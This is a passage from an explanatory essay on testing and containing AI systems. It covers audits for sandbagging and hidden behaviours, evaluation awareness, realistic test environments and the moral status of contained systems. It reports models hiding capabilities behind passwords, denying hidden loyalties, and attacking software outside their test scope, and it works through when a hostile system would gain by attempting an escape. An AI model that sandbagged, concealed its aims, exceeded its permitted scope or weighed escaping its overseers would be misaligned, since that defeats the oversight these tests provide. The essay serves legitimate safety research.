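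Sandbagging proved harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five versions of one model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to talk to the models, study transcripts and put probes on their activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

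The red team had given the harmless models odd habits that looked suspicious in transcripts, such as switching languages and using double negatives. Probes indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, and were much more useful there than reading its output. But the odd habits also triggered the probes.

False alarms would matter even more outside a game, where deception may be rare. If one run in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90 per cent of deceptive runs and 1 per cent of honest ones, fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Examiners could still use the probe to choose which runs to study closely, if they had time to do so.

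The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and its score rose to two of five. Training on a single correct answer brought every sandbagger up to its full ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, which made the sandbaggers hard to pick out. Many purposes don't require knowing whether a model was holding back. Someone who wants to know how dangerous it could be, for example, can train it a little and measure it again. But this requires a correct answer to train on, and the blue team took its answers from a stronger model. A laboratory testing the most capable system in existence may have nowhere to get them. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own may be harder to bring up to its full ability than one that underperforms until it is given a password.

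For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, enough to give meaningful percentages. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained to deny it. An AI investigator examined each model and listed ten guesses, at least nine of which had to be wrong. With ordinary chat, the list included the right behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many openings for the target to continue, which required no access to the target's activations. Tools that read or altered activations helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or made the results worse with those trained hardest to conceal their behaviour. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure the rate of false alarms.

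### The dilemma of realism

Sandboxing makes it harder to counter evaluation awareness with more realistic tests. A sealed environment has no live websites or colleagues who answer email, and its data is often invented. Any of these can reveal to a model that it is being tested. A more realistic environment needs more contact with the outside world, and a model that misbehaves there may act against real people, as agents did in AISI's tests.

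AISI tested Astra in a sealed environment, using difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated every response from the simulated internet. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

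No real project was at risk, but the result is hard to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it rightly believes are fake, these runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. In earlier incidents, Anthropic's models had called real systems simulated and kept attacking them, so a model's written belief that its targets are fake is little assurance that it would leave real ones alone.

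OpenAI tried a compromise, testing Astra on real tasks without letting its actions affect anything outside the simulation. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra continue from there while another model simulated the tools. A judge model then compared each original with Astra's version and had to pick the original. It chose Astra's version 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

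That is fairly close, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference persisted when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had said it suspected a test. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though the filter would have missed any awareness the models did not state.

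Even when a test uses anonymised real conversations, a model can recognise it as a test if the simulated tools answer inconsistently, as OpenAI acknowledges in the post that Infobae describes. Each generation of models is also better at noticing such inconsistencies, so newer models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to older ones.

Making a test scenario more realistic may not be enough to keep a model from recognizing it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. This is a problem for the most important tests. To find out whether a model would seize control of a laboratory's servers, testers have to give it an unguarded opportunity to do so, and such opportunities are rare and suspicious in ordinary work.

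The virtual world that Armstrong and his co-authors considered for oracles relies on such suspicion, because a hostile system may never try to escape if it suspects that every opportunity is an exercise. Whether it holds back depends on what it could gain or lose. If it would gain ten times as much from a real escape as it would lose from a failed attempt in an exercise, it does better by trying unless it thinks the chance of an exercise is above ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent. But the same suspicion makes a system with no hostile aims more dangerous if it treats exercises as games in which anything goes.

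In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Testers could stop disguising their tests if a model did this, but to confirm that it did, they would have to compare its behavior when it thinks it is being watched with its behavior when it thinks it isn't, which again requires a convincing disguise. Developers can instead observe the model in real use, where no disguise is needed, but the model is then already outside the box.

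### Whether the contained system matters morally

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raise the concern that harm could occur inside the barrier. The contained system might have moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake, in which case its operators could wrong it by confining, deceiving or deleting it. The system might also simulate people to predict their reactions, in enough detail that the simulated people had moral status too, and discard them once it had its answer.

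Even a perfect sandbox would not protect against either possibility, and good testing practice would make both worse. The 3/*n* bound requires thousands of runs, and testers end each one when they have what they need. Realistic tests require deceiving the system about its situation, and honeypots require tempting or pressuring it. A simulated person might leave no trace in the answer that the operators read.

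Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has moral status. Its own statements are poor evidence, since a model trained on human writing can describe suffering whether or not it suffers, and its developers can train it to claim or deny that it suffers. Operators who take the possibility seriously can easily limit the memory and running time available for simulating anyone. They can also save a system's state after a test instead of deleting it, so that the system still exists if they later change their minds about its status.
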